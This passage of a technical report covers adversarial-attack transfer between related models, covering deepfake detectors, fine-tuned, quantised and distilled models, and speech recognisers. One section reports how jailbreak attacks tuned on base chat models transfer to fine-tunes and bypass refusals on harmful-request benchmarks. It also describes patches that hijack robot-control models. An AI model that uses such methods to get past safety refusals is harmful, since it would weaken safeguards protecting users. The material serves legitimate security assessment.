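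The alteration must raise the score of the attacker's intended label above every other label's on the target model, including labels that were already close behind the correct one. But an alteration usually changes several scores at once. In one attack that Stevinson and colleagues examined, the alteration that changed a classifier's label from "truck" to "car" also raised its score for "ship" and lowered its score for "horse". On a second model with a different arrangement of classes, those side effects could make "ship" the top label instead.

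## Listing what two systems share, and how much each part matters

Estimating transfer from gradients requires access to both models, which the people assessing a system often lack. Facts about where a model came from are easier to get. A kinship inventory collects these facts in a table, with a column for the source, a column for the target and a row for each part the two might share. A forecaster can use the inventory to find similar pairs of models for which transfer has been measured, but it doesn't give a transfer rate by itself. A 2026 study of deepfake detectors gives an idea of how much each shared part matters.

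### Drawing up the inventory

The table below takes most of its rows from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's (2026) list of the minimum facts that a "software bill of materials" for an AI system should contain, and adapts them to predicting transfer. A software bill of materials lists a system's components, which helps an organisation find out whether it is running one with a known flaw. The G7 list is voluntary, so many systems will come without a bill of materials, but it is a good guide to what to ask for.

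| Part | What to write down | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model name and version, a hash of the weight file, and any earlier model it derives from | Model card, download page, the file itself |
| Exact backbone | Design and size, such as ResNet-34 and not just "a ResNet" | Configuration file, research paper |
| Architecture family | Convolutional network, Transformer or another type | Follows from the backbone |
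| Pretraining | The data, the task, and who did the training | Model card or paper of the pretrained model |
| Training data | Names and versions of the datasets, and any overlap between them | Dataset pages, paper, supplier |
| Preprocessing | Input size and pixel scaling, or the tokenizer | Code, configuration file |
| Defences | Adversarial training, filters on input and output | Security documentation, supplier |

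A system with several models needs these rows for each of them, because two chatbots may have nothing in common except an image encoder.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If two weight files have the same hash, the models share all their weights, and an input that fools one should fool the other as long as the preprocessing also matches. Different hashes don't show that two models are unrelated, because fine-tuning a model, or just saving it in another number format, produces a completely new hash. Such relationships have to be identified from the entry for earlier models. The G7 working group calls this information lineage, and includes in it any model that the developer fine-tuned, or distilled by training a new model to imitate it.

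Two systems' training datasets are rarely identical or completely separate, so the inventory should record whether one contains the other or they partly overlap. It should also record the source of each fact, because a configuration file the forecaster has opened is better evidence than a supplier's brochure, and both are better than a guess from the model's size.

Some cells will stay empty, and readers can easily mistake an empty cell for "different". Under CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its international partners, whoever draws up the list should state whether they don't know a missing fact or are withholding it. The reader's next step depends on which it is. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a published attack on a ResNet-34 detector threatens the deepfake detector it has bought. The supplier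 confirms that its product is a ResNet-34, refuses to name the training data, and doesn't know how the backbone was pretrained because it got the weights from somebody else. The bank can press for the training data in its contract. For the pretraining, it would have to trace the weights further back or consider both the case where the two detectors share it and the case where they don't.

CISA also advises making a new list for every release. A hosted model can change without its name changing, so the list needs a date as well as a version.

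### Sixty detectors that differ in known ways

To find out how much each row matters, Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, one for every combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Three of the backbones are convolutional networks (ResNet-34, Xception and EfficientNet-B4) and three are Transformers (DeiT-S, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). Half the detectors were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday things, and half were pretrained to recognise faces. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake (swapped faces, faces with transferred expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces), and the fifth contained all four kinds.

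The test used 2,000 manipulated images, spread evenly over the four kinds of manipulation. For each detector in turn, the researchers altered all 2,000 so that the detector would pass them as authentic, with no pixel value moving by more than 8/255, and then showed the altered images to the other 59. This gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs of source and target. They did it twice, with two attacks:

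- AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks. The version here combined two methods that follow gradients with one that searches at random.
- CW-EOT is named after Carlini and Wagner, who devised its loss, and after "expectation over transformation". The altered image has to fool the source by a margin, on average over slight random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise.

Direct attacks succeeded on 99.8% of images under AutoAttack and 99.96% under CW-EOT, averaged over the detectors, so the transfer rate and the retained share are practically the same in this study.

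Comparing all pairs that share a backbone with all pairs that don't could mislead, because models that share one thing often share others. Two developers who pick the same backbone may well download the same pretrained weights too. Mamede and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that matched each other in everything else they had varied. For example, one group combines sources that had ImageNet pretraining and learned from swapped faces with targets that had face-recognition pretraining and learned from synthetic faces. With six backbones on each side, this group has 36 pairs, six of which share a backbone. The matched comparison is the mean transfer rate of those six minus the mean of the other 30.

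There are 100 such combinations of pretraining and training data for source and target. Ten drop out because the only detector in them that could share the target's backbone is the target itself. The estimate is the average of the remaining 90 differences. The comparison for pretraining works the same way, but holds the backbones and training data fixed and averages 870 differences. The training data comparison averages 132 differences and leaves out detectors trained on all four kinds of fake, because their data include the data used to train the others. The architecture family comparison averages 100 differences and leaves out pairs with the same backbone, so it measures the effect of a shared family on models with different backbones.

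The table gives the gain in transfer rate from sharing each part, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
| Training data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |
| Architecture family | 3.7 (1.7 to 5.8) | 7.1 (4.4 to 9.9) |

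The intervals account for the pairs not being independent. Every detector appears in 118 of the 3,540 pairs, so one unusual detector could affect many of them. The researchers removed each detector in turn, recomputed the whole estimate, and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. All eight gains remained statistically significant after correction for the 19 tests. The main ordering also held when the researchers dropped all the detectors that shared one backbone or one training set.

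### The ranking depends on the attack

Under AutoAttack, sharing the exact backbone matters most by a wide margin, and sharing training data hardly matters. Under CW-EOT, pretraining and training data both matter more than the backbone. The gain from a shared backbone is 8.9 points smaller under CW-EOT than under AutoAttack, while the gains from shared pretraining and training data are 11.9 and 15.8 points larger. These differences are too large to be chance, and only the difference for architecture family is within the range of error.

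Suppose an attacker can craft adversarial inputs on either of two source systems. One shares only the target's backbone, while the other shares its pretraining and training data but has a different backbone. The first is probably the greater threat under AutoAttack, and the second under CW-EOT. A forecaster therefore needs to know the type of attack, as well as what the systems share, to predict which source's attacks will transfer better.

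Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between models. They measured neither gradients nor internal representations, so this is a conjecture, though a reasonable one. An alteration that has to survive small rotations and shifts can't depend on the exact position of each pixel, as many quirks of a particular backbone probably do. It may instead rely more on patterns that all the models learned from the data.

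Percentage points can exaggerate the shift. Under AutoAttack, pairs with the same pretraining had a mean transfer rate of 12%, compared with 2% and 3% for the two kinds of mixed pair. Under CW-EOT, matching pairs averaged 27% for ImageNet and 33% for face recognition, while mixed pairs averaged 6% and 12%. Shared pretraining therefore added more than twice as many percentage points under CW-EOT as under AutoAttack, but it multiplied the rate by only about three, compared with about five under AutoAttack. Pretraining thus matters more under CW-EOT only when measured by the number of extra failures. The backbone still matters most under AutoAttack on either scale.

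In 750 of the 870 matched comparisons for shared pretraining, the source and target had different backbones, and weights from one design don't fit another. Most of the measured gain therefore comes from pretraining on the same data for the same task rather than from copied weights. In 40 of the 90 comparisons for a shared backbone, the detectors with the same backbone also had the same pretraining, so they started from the same weights before learning their particular kind of fake. The 22.3 points for a shared backbone are an average over these pairs and pairs that shared only the design.

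Overlap in training data didn't guarantee transfer. Under CW-EOT, attacks transferred in both directions between the detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and those trained on swapped faces, transferred expressions or synthetic faces, at average rates of 24% or more. With the detectors trained on edited faces, the rates were only 13% to 14%, even though the larger training set contained those faces. These averages don't hold other factors fixed, but they suggest that containing another system's training data is not equivalent to having the same training data.

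The researchers also checked whether some groups make better sources than others by comparing transfer in both directions between Transformers and convolutional networks, between the two kinds of pretraining, and between broad and narrow training sets. None of the six comparisons (three for each attack) was significant after correction. The largest estimate, 6 points in favour of face-recognition sources under CW-EOT, had an interval from −1.3 to 13.2. Transfer between a given pair can still be stronger in one direction, as it was between the digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues, but the labels in the inventory did not reliably predict which direction.

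### One source or many

The transfer rate averaged over all pairs was 7.2% under AutoAttack and 19.5% under CW-EOT. The best-of-many rate, for an attacker who may use either attack and any detector except the target, averaged 96.4%. Even the most resistant target failed on 63% of the images it had previously caught.

Mamede and colleagues then excluded the sources most closely related to the target, namely those with the same backbone and those whose training fakes included all of the target's. The best-of-many rate fell to 64.5%. CW-EOT alone reached nearly the same rate, at 62.6%, while AutoAttack alone reached 29.7%. AutoAttack's steep drop fits the earlier finding that its transfer depends mainly on the backbone.

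The 64.5% rate includes transfer between related models, so it doesn't measure transfer between unrelated ones. The rule leaves 30 sources for a target trained on one kind of fake and 40 for a target trained on all four, and half of them have the same pretraining as the target. Under CW-EOT, sharing pretraining helped transfer more than sharing anything else. The rule also allowed partial overlap in training fakes, so the sources for a target trained on all four kinds could include models trained only on part of the target's data. A pool without shared pretraining would probably give a lower rate, though the study doesn't report one.

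The 62% figure doesn't require any single source to transfer well. If 30 sources succeeded independently, a transfer rate of about 3% each would be enough to reach it. Real successes overlap, so the actual rates must have been higher. A system that limits or monitors repeated submissions makes it harder for the attacker to find out which of the 60 or 80 altered versions of an image works.

One source column in the inventory is seldom enough, because the attacker chooses the source model. If a detector's owner compares it with a single distant model and finds little in common, that result applies only to that model, and an attacker can look for a closer one. The inventory should therefore have a column for each public model that a capable attacker might plausibly use, starting with those that share the target's backbone or pretraining.

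### Why the gains can't simply be added

Adding the table's points for each shared part to the mean rate does not predict transfer accurately. For example, adding the 21.3 points for shared pretraining to the CW-EOT mean of 19.5% gives about 41%, but pairs with shared pretraining averaged 27% and 33%. The sum is too high because these pairs make up nearly half of all pairs, so the mean already reflects their higher rates.

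Starting from pairs that share nothing avoids the double counting, but the effect of sharing one part can still depend on whether another is shared. Suppose the transfer rate is 2% when two models share neither backbone nor pretraining, 6% when they share only the pretraining, 10% when they share only the backbone, and 50% when they share both. Sharing the backbone adds 8 points when the pretraining differs and 44 when it is shared, or 26 on average. A forecaster who adds that average to 2% predicts 28% for a pair that shares only the backbone, nearly three times the true rate. Matched comparisons report such averages, so they can't show whether sharing one part increases transfer more when another part is also shared.

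It is safer to start from the study's rate for the group of measured pairs that most resembles the pair in question. This is possible because Mamede and colleagues released the results for every pair. The starting rate can depend heavily on an unknown entry. If nobody can find out how the target was pretrained, the average rate under CW-EOT could be around 30% or around 9%. A forecaster who enters "different" without noting that the pretraining is unknown has chosen the lower figure without evidence.

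The study also covers only one task with two possible answers, one limit on the size of the alteration, and detectors with no defence against attack. Many of these detectors were weak. Their mean AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine image, was 93% on the kind of fake each had trained for but 75% on a mixture of all the manipulations, where guessing would give 50%. Weak detectors may well have flagged many of the test images by a thin margin, and thin margins make transfer easier. Transfer rates for a strong commercial detector could be lower.

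"Different training data" also overstates the difference, because all 60 detectors were trained on the same genuine images and only the fakes varied. Models trained on wholly separate data might differ more. Preprocessing also varied slightly with pretraining. The two kinds of pretraining used different pixel scaling, and the Xception detectors took larger images after ImageNet pretraining than after face-recognition pretraining, so a little of the gain credited to pretraining may come from preprocessing.

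Finally, the researchers trained each configuration only once. No two detectors share the same backbone, pretraining and training data, so the study didn't measure transfer between two training runs of the same recipe, the most closely related pair possible. It also can't show how much the rates would change if the detectors were retrained.

### Splitting a single alteration into parts

In an earlier attempt to separate the same influences, *Adversarial Example Decomposition*, He, Lou and colleagues (2018) proposed that every adversarial change is the sum of three parts: one due to chance differences between training runs, one due to the architecture and one due to the data. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

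To isolate the first part, they trained ten networks of the same design, ResNet18, from different random starting points. They tuned one alteration to the first network and another to the remaining nine together. Whatever works on nine networks at once should owe little to the accidents of any one of them. They then removed from the first alteration everything that pointed in the direction of the second:

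δ_run = δ − (δ · u) u

where δ is the alteration tuned to the first network and u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the alteration tuned to the other nine. What is left, δ_run, should exploit only the peculiarities of the first network.

It mostly did. The full alteration changed the first network's answer on 68.3% of images and the answers of five fresh ResNet18 networks on 46.7%. The leftover part worked on 60.2% of images for the first network but only 20.3% for the fresh ones. The alteration tuned to the nine others worked about equally well on both, at 63.7% for the first network and 59.5% for the fresh ones.

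The lengths that He and colleagues report for the two parts imply a cosine of about 0.28 between the full alteration and the shared direction, so only about 8% of the alteration's squared length lay along that direction. Surprisingly, the full alteration still worked on nearly half of the images when tested on new networks. Thin margins could explain this, as in the first-order estimate.

To separate architecture from data, the researchers repeated the procedure across four architectures. For each one, they tuned alterations to several networks of each of the other three and averaged them. They called this average the data part and what remained the architecture part. They then tested the architecture part on networks they had not used to make it.

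| Source design | Fresh networks of the same design | Fresh networks of the other designs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 36.9% | 30.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.1% | 26.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| SENet18 | 38.6% | 29.8% |

The architecture part worked better on its own design each time, but for ResNet18 the difference is under seven points. He and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is only approximate. They assumed that the parts are at right angles to one another. If that were exactly true, subtracting the amount of the shared direction that the formula prescribes should give the cleanest separation, but they got the cleanest separation by subtracting 1.2 times that amount. They also trained the networks for only ten passes through the data.

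The experiment can't show that the "data part" comes from the data, because all the networks learned from the same images. The part got its name by elimination, because it was what remained after averaging out the training run and the architecture.

### Sixty-nine classifiers with the same training data

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, turned the problem round and used transfer to measure how alike two models are. They took 69 published image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet and all between 79% and 83% accurate, and left out any that had used extra training data. For each pair they kept the images that both models classified correctly, measured the failure rate in both directions with a gradient attack of 50 steps, averaged the two rates and took the logarithm:

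similarity(A, B) = ln(100 × average of the two failure rates)

Two systems that always fail on each other's attacks score ln 100, or about 4.6. The score averages the transfer rates in the two directions, so a pair with rates of 60% and 10% scores the same as a pair with 35% both ways. It therefore can't replace a directed transfer rate.

The researchers also trained or collected many versions of two designs, ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer (ViT-S), to see how much architecture matters compared with training. Undoing the logarithm converts the mean scores back into typical failure rates.

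| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point only | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as the kind of supervision | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The mean score across the 69 architectures was 2.73, which corresponds to about 15%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture separates models more than training does. The comparison is somewhat biased towards architecture, as they partly acknowledge, because the 69 models also differ in their starting points, settings and, to some extent, training methods.

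Hwang and colleagues then broke each architecture down into 13 features and fitted a statistical model that predicted how similar two networks are from the features on which they differ. The basic type of network mattered most. In the published version of the paper, the design of the first layer, the input resolution and the kind of normalisation came next, while several variants of convolution designed for efficiency made little difference.

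Sorting the 69 models into ten groups by similarity mostly separated them by architecture family, with some exceptions. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network, but it was grouped with Transformers such as Swin-T, whose first layer also cuts the image into patches of four by four pixels. A Vision Transformer with patches of 32 by 32 pixels was grouped mostly with convolutional networks, while the version with patches of 16 by 16 fell in a different group. The family name in an inventory is therefore a rough guide, and the first layer and input size are worth recording beside it.

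### What the 2026 study confirms

In both the older studies and the detector study, a shared design raised transfer, and sharing the exact design mattered more than sharing the broad family. In the detector study, a common family added only 3.7 or 7.1 points when pairs with the same backbone were excluded. That is a modest gain for the feature that Hwang and colleagues found most important, but they had only one training set and so could not compare architecture with data.

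The AutoAttack results support their conclusion that architecture matters more than training, but the CW-EOT results do not. Under CW-EOT, common pretraining and common data each mattered more than a common backbone. On eight of the 69 models, they also found a correlation of 0.98 between similarity scores from their own attack and from AutoAttack, and concluded that the choice of attack hardly matters as long as the attack is strong. That finding can be consistent with the disagreement between AutoAttack and CW-EOT. With the same training data throughout, most of the variation between their pairs came from architecture, so two attacks could rank the pairs alike. The attacks disagreed once pretraining and data varied too.

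The detector study gives better evidence than He and colleagues could that data has a separate influence, because it compared models trained on different fakes. It also qualifies their account of a data part that works equally well on every design, which was based on networks with identical training data. Among the detectors, the benefit of shared data was 3 points under one attack and 19 under another. The detector study has no evidence on the part due to the training run, so the better guide there is still the failure rates of just under 70% that Hwang and colleagues found between differently initialised copies.

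## Close relatives: fine-tuned, compressed and retrained versions of one model

None of the 60 deepfake detectors was derived directly from another, but many deployed models are derived from a public one. A company may download a public model, fine-tune it for its own task and then compress it to run on a phone. An attacker who guesses which public model the company used can develop attacks using that model's weights. How well those attacks transfer depends on what the company's model kept from the original.

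| Relative | What the two models share | What sets them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and fine-tuned version | Starting weights, design, usually the tokenizer | However far fine-tuning moved the weights |
| Two fine-tunes of one base | Starting weights and design | Two separate sets of changes |
| Successive checkpoints | All training up to the earlier one | The training since then |
| Quantised or pruned copy | Nearly everything | Rounded weights, or some weights set to zero |
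| Distilled copy | The original's answers | Weights, and often design and size |
| Same recipe trained again | Design, data and settings | Every weight |

### A base model and its fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. The two models' gradients should therefore still point in roughly the same direction, and an attack optimized against the base model should have much of the effect of a direct attack on the fine-tuned one.

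In speech recognition, an attack built on a base model also works on fine-tuned versions of it. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned four public speech recognisers, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. It then added a faint sound to the speech, tuned to the base model and with about 1/500 of the speech's power. The fine-tuned models' average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%, making the transcripts useless.

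Across the same twelve combinations of model and language, the attack raised the base models' average word error rate from 24.5% to 136%. It added 111 points on these models, which it was tuned to, and about two thirds as much, 76 points, on the fine-tuned models. This fraction compares the increase on the fine-tuned models with the increase on the source models, not with the effect of a direct attack on the fine-tuned models, so it isn't a retained share. The attack was untargeted, so any mistake in the transcript counted.

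The figure is lower for language models when the attack has a harder goal, such as getting a chatbot to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight openly released chat models separately on each of five datasets of general instructions, code or mathematics. They tried two published attacks, tuning each once to the base model and once to the fine-tuned model. The table shows the results on requests from HarmBench, averaged over the five fine-tuned versions of each base model.

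| | Tuned to the fine-tuned model | Tuned to its base | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 27% to 70% | 12% to 41% | 30% to 59% |
| Second attack | 18% to 99% | 10% to 78% | 42% to 78% |

On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the shares were similar, at 32% to 56% for the first attack and 39% to 79% for the second. Prompts generally transferred better to a model when they were tuned to its own base model rather than an unrelated one, as expected if the model inherits the weakness from its base.

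The shares in the table are close to retained shares but probably a little low. Tan and colleagues count a prompt as transferred only if it succeeds on both the base and the fine-tuned model, but they divide by all prompts, including those that failed on the base. If a security team already knows that a prompt works on the base, the chance that it transfers is higher than the table suggests.

The fine-tuning was also light, with a single pass through 8,000 to 80,000 examples at a low learning rate. How a developer adapts the model matters somewhat. Tan and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded up to 4 points more often on models adapted with LoRA, which freezes the base's weights and trains small additions to them, than on ordinary fine-tunes. A further round of training on human preferences lowered success by 5 to 13 points. If a direct attack would succeed on 60% of requests,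 a reasonable first guess is that an attack tuned to the base would succeed on 18% to 47%, or fewer if the developer has since added safety training.

Robot-control models show a steeper drop. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, placed a specially designed patch in the robot's view, and counted a success only if the robot completed a task of the attacker's choosing instead of the user's. They tested two pairs of closely related models:

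- For MolmoAct, they tuned the patch to a version fine-tuned on a robot dataset called RT-1, where it succeeded in 48.1% of trials. On the pretrained version without that fine-tuning, it succeeded in 18.4%.
- For InstructVLA, they tuned the patch to a version that receives only camera images and instructions, where it succeeded in 33.1% of trials. On a version that also receives the robot's own state as an input, it succeeded in 9.2%.

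The transferred rates are 38% and 28% of the rates on the source. Huang and colleagues report no direct attack on the two targets, so these aren't retained shares in the strict sense either. If a direct attack on the pretrained MolmoAct succeeded only 30% of the time, the retained share would be 61%. The transferred attacks did have an effect, since random-noise patches succeeded in only about 1% of trials on MolmoAct and 3% on InstructVLA. On the second InstructVLA, though, the robot's path was on average closer to the user's task than to the attacker's.

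The MolmoAct test measured transfer from a fine-tuned model to its parent, but an attacker would normally have the public parent and attack the private descendant. Transfer can be asymmetric, so the 18.4% is only a rough guide to the rate from parent to descendant. In the InstructVLA pair, the extra input gives the target information that the patch can't alter, which may explain why that pair's rate fell further.

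### A shared family name is not shared weights

Developers often release a model in several sizes under one name, and a forecaster could easily mistake these for versions derived from one base model. One of the attacks Tan and colleagues tested used Meta's Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a fine-tune of it, as source models. It succeeded on 38.4% of HarmBench requests against other fine-tunes of Llama 2 7B, but on only 1.2% against fine-tunes of Llama 2 13B. The same prompts succeeded on 23.6% against fine-tunes of a model from another company, DeepSeek.

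The 13B model has its own weights, with a different shape from the 7B model's, so its fine-tunes inherited nothing directly from either source. They were also harder to attack, but that explains only part of the drop to about 1%, because the first attack in the table succeeded on 27% of requests when tuned to them directly. Other attacks in the study transferred between unrelated base models much more often, so 1% is not a general limit on transfer between separately trained models.

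Adversarial inputs can also transfer between models of different sizes in the same family. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that altered speech tuned to Whisper-small also worked on the smaller Whisper-tiny and on Whisper-large.

### Two fine-tunes of one base

An attacker can also start from a sibling, meaning another model fine-tuned from the same base. The sibling might be public, or the attacker might have trained it.

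The gradient formula suggests that siblings are usually less alike than parent and child. Suppose the base model's gradient has length 4, and each fine-tuning adds a change of length 3 at right angles to it. The cosine between the base and either fine-tuned model is then 0.8. If the two changes are also at right angles to each other, the cosine between the siblings is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the base is a better source than one sibling for an attack on the other. But if both fine-tunings made the same change to the gradient, the siblings' cosine would be 1 and the sibling would be the better source.

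Siblings can share such changes when both developers fine-tune for the same purpose or use the same defence. Nafez and colleagues tested the second case. They hardened speech recognisers by including sounds tuned to the base model in the fine-tuning data. They then played the attacker, who applies the same procedure to the same base with other data and tunes the attack to the result. Across three models and two languages, the hardened recognisers had these average word error rates:

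| Input to the hardened recogniser | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 15% |
| Attack tuned to the base | 23% |
| Attack tuned to a sibling hardened in the same way | 57% |

Testing only attacks from the base would have made the defence look nearly complete. The full version of the defence, which also trains on sounds tuned partly to the model being hardened, lowered the figure for sibling models to 43% and protected almost as well against attacks from the base.

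These siblings shared a defence aimed specifically at the base, so the result doesn't show that siblings are generally better sources than the base. For two ordinary fine-tunes with different purposes, the transfer rate from the base is a sensible starting point, and the rate from one sibling to the other is probably somewhat lower. A forecast for hardened models needs a separate test with a sibling hardened in the same way.

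### Successive checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. A later checkpoint inherits the earlier one's weaknesses, so the question is how quickly further training removes them.

The amount of further training seems to predict transfer poorly. Nafez and colleagues report that attacks on the base model still transferred to versions fine-tuned on as much as 1,000 hours of speech. In the MolmoAct test, the two versions were only one round of fine-tuning apart, but attack success differed by more than half. The two results involve different tasks and goals, and an attacker who only wants garbled text needs less of the attack's effect to transfer than one who wants a robot to pick up a particular object.

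The word "checkpoint" can also mislead, because developers use it for any released set of weights, not only for stages of one training run. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested attacks on Demucs, a model that removes background noise from speech, and calls it surprising that the attacks didn't transfer among three available checkpoints. The names dns48, dns64 and master64 suggest that these were separately trained models, so their weights may have had nothing in common.

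If a provider updates a hosted model every few weeks, a forecaster should assume that an attack on the last version still works on the new one at a reduced rate, and then check by rerunning the old inputs. If their success rate falls sharply, that may be only because the provider trained the new version to refuse them. If the old version's weights are available, new inputs tuned to it give a fairer estimate of transfer.

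### Quantised and pruned copies

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. An 8-bit weight can take only 256 values, so the compressed model's weights are rounded versions of the original's. Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Developers use both methods to make models smaller or faster, and choose settings that barely affect accuracy.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, measured what this does to transfer in two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet. The networks read a person's brain activity and decide which of four movements the person is imagining. The measure of transfer is a retained share based on lost accuracy:

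retained share = (accuracy on unaltered inputs − accuracy under the transferred attack) / (accuracy on unaltered inputs − accuracy under a direct attack)

A direct attack reduced the original EEGNet's accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8%, a loss of 34.6 percentage points. An attack tuned to a copy with half its weights pruned caused 92.8% of that loss, or about 32 points, when applied to the original.

| Copy | Gradient cosine with the original | Retained share, original to copy | Retained share, copy to original |
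|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 8-bit | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.997 |
| EEGNet, half pruned | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.928 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit | 0.996 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| ShallowConvNet, half pruned | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.904 |

The retained shares follow the cosines closely, so the first-order estimate works well for models this similar. It works less well for comparing different people's models within one kind of copy. Rehman and Shafique trained separate models for nine people, and those whose models had higher cosines didn't consistently have higher transfer.

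Neither kind of compression made the models safer against direct attack. With 70% of its weights pruned, EEGNet was only 26% accurate on unaltered inputs, and guessing would give 25%, so the small drop in its accuracy under direct attack doesn't show that pruning made it safer. The main comparison used simulated 8-bit models, but in a check, an actual low-power device gave the same answers as the simulation 95% to 98% of the time.

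Large language models seem to behave similarly. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weights of one fine-tuned version of each base model to 8 or 4 bits, the success rate of attacks developed on the base model rose or fell by at most 6 points.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) reports a result that looks quite different. One type of adversarial patch succeeded against the image classifier Swin-S 92% of the time at 32 bits but only 62% at 8 bits. The drop is evidence of lost transfer only if a patch tuned directly to the 8-bit copy does better. If that patch also succeeded only 62% of the time, the retained share would be 100%, and the 8-bit copy would just be harder to attack.

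Gradient masking can also distort such comparisons, because rounding turns a smooth function into flat steps with zero gradient. Rehman and Shafique avoided this problem by using a simulated version with usable gradients.

For an 8-bit copy, the forecast should be close to the success rate of a direct attack. Evidence from two small networks suggests that pruning half the weights lowers that rate by perhaps 5% to 10%. The effect of heavier compression needs to be measured separately.

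### Distilled copies

A distilled model is trained to imitate the original model's answers and is usually smaller. It therefore inherits behaviour from the original but no weights, unless the developer also initialises it with some of the original's weights.

The new model can inherit weaknesses through the original's answers, even though it normally learns from answers to ordinary inputs and nothing in the procedure forces the two models to agree on adversarial ones. If the original relies on a fragile pattern, its answers reflect that pattern, and training a new model to match them encourages it to use the pattern too. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues with deliberately mislabelled pictures showed that a new network can learn such patterns from labels alone.

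Copying a model by querying it is a kind of distillation, so attacks tuned to such copies offer some evidence about transfer between a model and its distilled versions. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) describes copies built from 50,000 queries to an 8-bit model running on a small device. Attacks tuned to these copies worked on the device even though its own gradients were unusable. The paper says both that the attacks worked equally well on full-precision models and that the attack is less effective at full precision, so it doesn't settle how much precision matters. It also tests transfer from the copy to the original, while a defender with a distilled product usually needs to know about transfer from a public original to the private copy.

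A distilled language model may never have learned to refuse if the original model's answers included few refusals. It might then comply even with unaltered harmful requests, so the run with unaltered requests described earlier is essential.

The rate of transfer to a distilled copy probably falls between the rates for a fine-tuned version and an independently trained model, but that range is very wide. A forecaster can narrow it by finding out whether the copy started from the original's weights and whether the two share a design and tokenizer. If the developer pruned the original and used distillation only to restore its accuracy, the copy is closer to a pruned one.

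### The same recipe trained again

Two models trained with the same design, data and settings but from different random starting points end up with different weights. Many adversarial inputs still transfer between image classifiers trained this way, and Hwang and colleagues found failure rates of just under 70%. Far fewer transfer between speech recognition models trained this way.

*SoK: The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), a survey with its own experiments, reports on nine copies of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The researchers took 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly and altered them so that one copy would instead transcribe them as one of 11 chosen sentences, such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 altered recordings made another copy output the chosen sentence, or even include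 it among its ten most likely transcriptions. A second type of attack produced roughly a quarter of a million more recordings, and none of those transferred either.

Using the same seed made no difference. Graphics processors don't always run calculations in the same order, which creates tiny rounding differences that can lead to a different model after two days of training. Knowing the complete training recipe, including the seed, is therefore not the same as having the weights.

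The number of recordings makes the result look more precise than it is. If n independent tries all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 17,243 independent tries, the limit would be 0.02%, but all the altered recordings came from the same 98 originals. Counting only the originals as independent gives a limit of about 3%, which is still very low compared with the rates for image classifiers.

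Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of target transcription. The researchers also tried a much easier target, the transcription that the source model ranked second most likely, which might differ from the correct one by a couple of words. Transfer then rose to 6.5% for faint alterations and 40% for stronger ones. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3% and 31%. The copies evidently shared some weaknesses, but these weren't enough to make an unrelated sentence the most likely transcription.

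*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes a more general version of the same explanation, that attacks transfer worse when their target is more specific. An attack on an image classifier with ten classes has only nine wrong answers to choose from, while a vocabulary of 170,000 words allows about 10²⁶ five-word sequences. The paper also presents targeted attacks that do transfer, on speech recognisers that first learned from speech without transcripts (self-supervised pretraining). *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites earlier work on a speech-command model that also attributed poor transfer to vocabulary size, as well as to recurrent layers, which process a recording step by step and carry information forward.

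*SoK: A Modularized Approach* (2021), another survey, argues that the problem was the DeepSpeech attacks, which were fitted too closely to their source, rather than the models. It suggests that how robust an attack's features are may matter more than how similar the models are. In its own tests, five of ten spoken commands transferred to other recognisers when the alteration was moderately loud. The zero result therefore reflects the two attacks used as much as it reflects DeepSpeech.

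Requiring a specific target output can't fully explain why attacks fail to transfer, because the attacks on the Demucs noise removers only had to make the output unintelligible and still failed to transfer. Even attacks tuned to two of the three Demucs models together only slightly worsened the sound quality of the third. The alterations had to be inaudible, however, which limited how much the attacker could change the audio.

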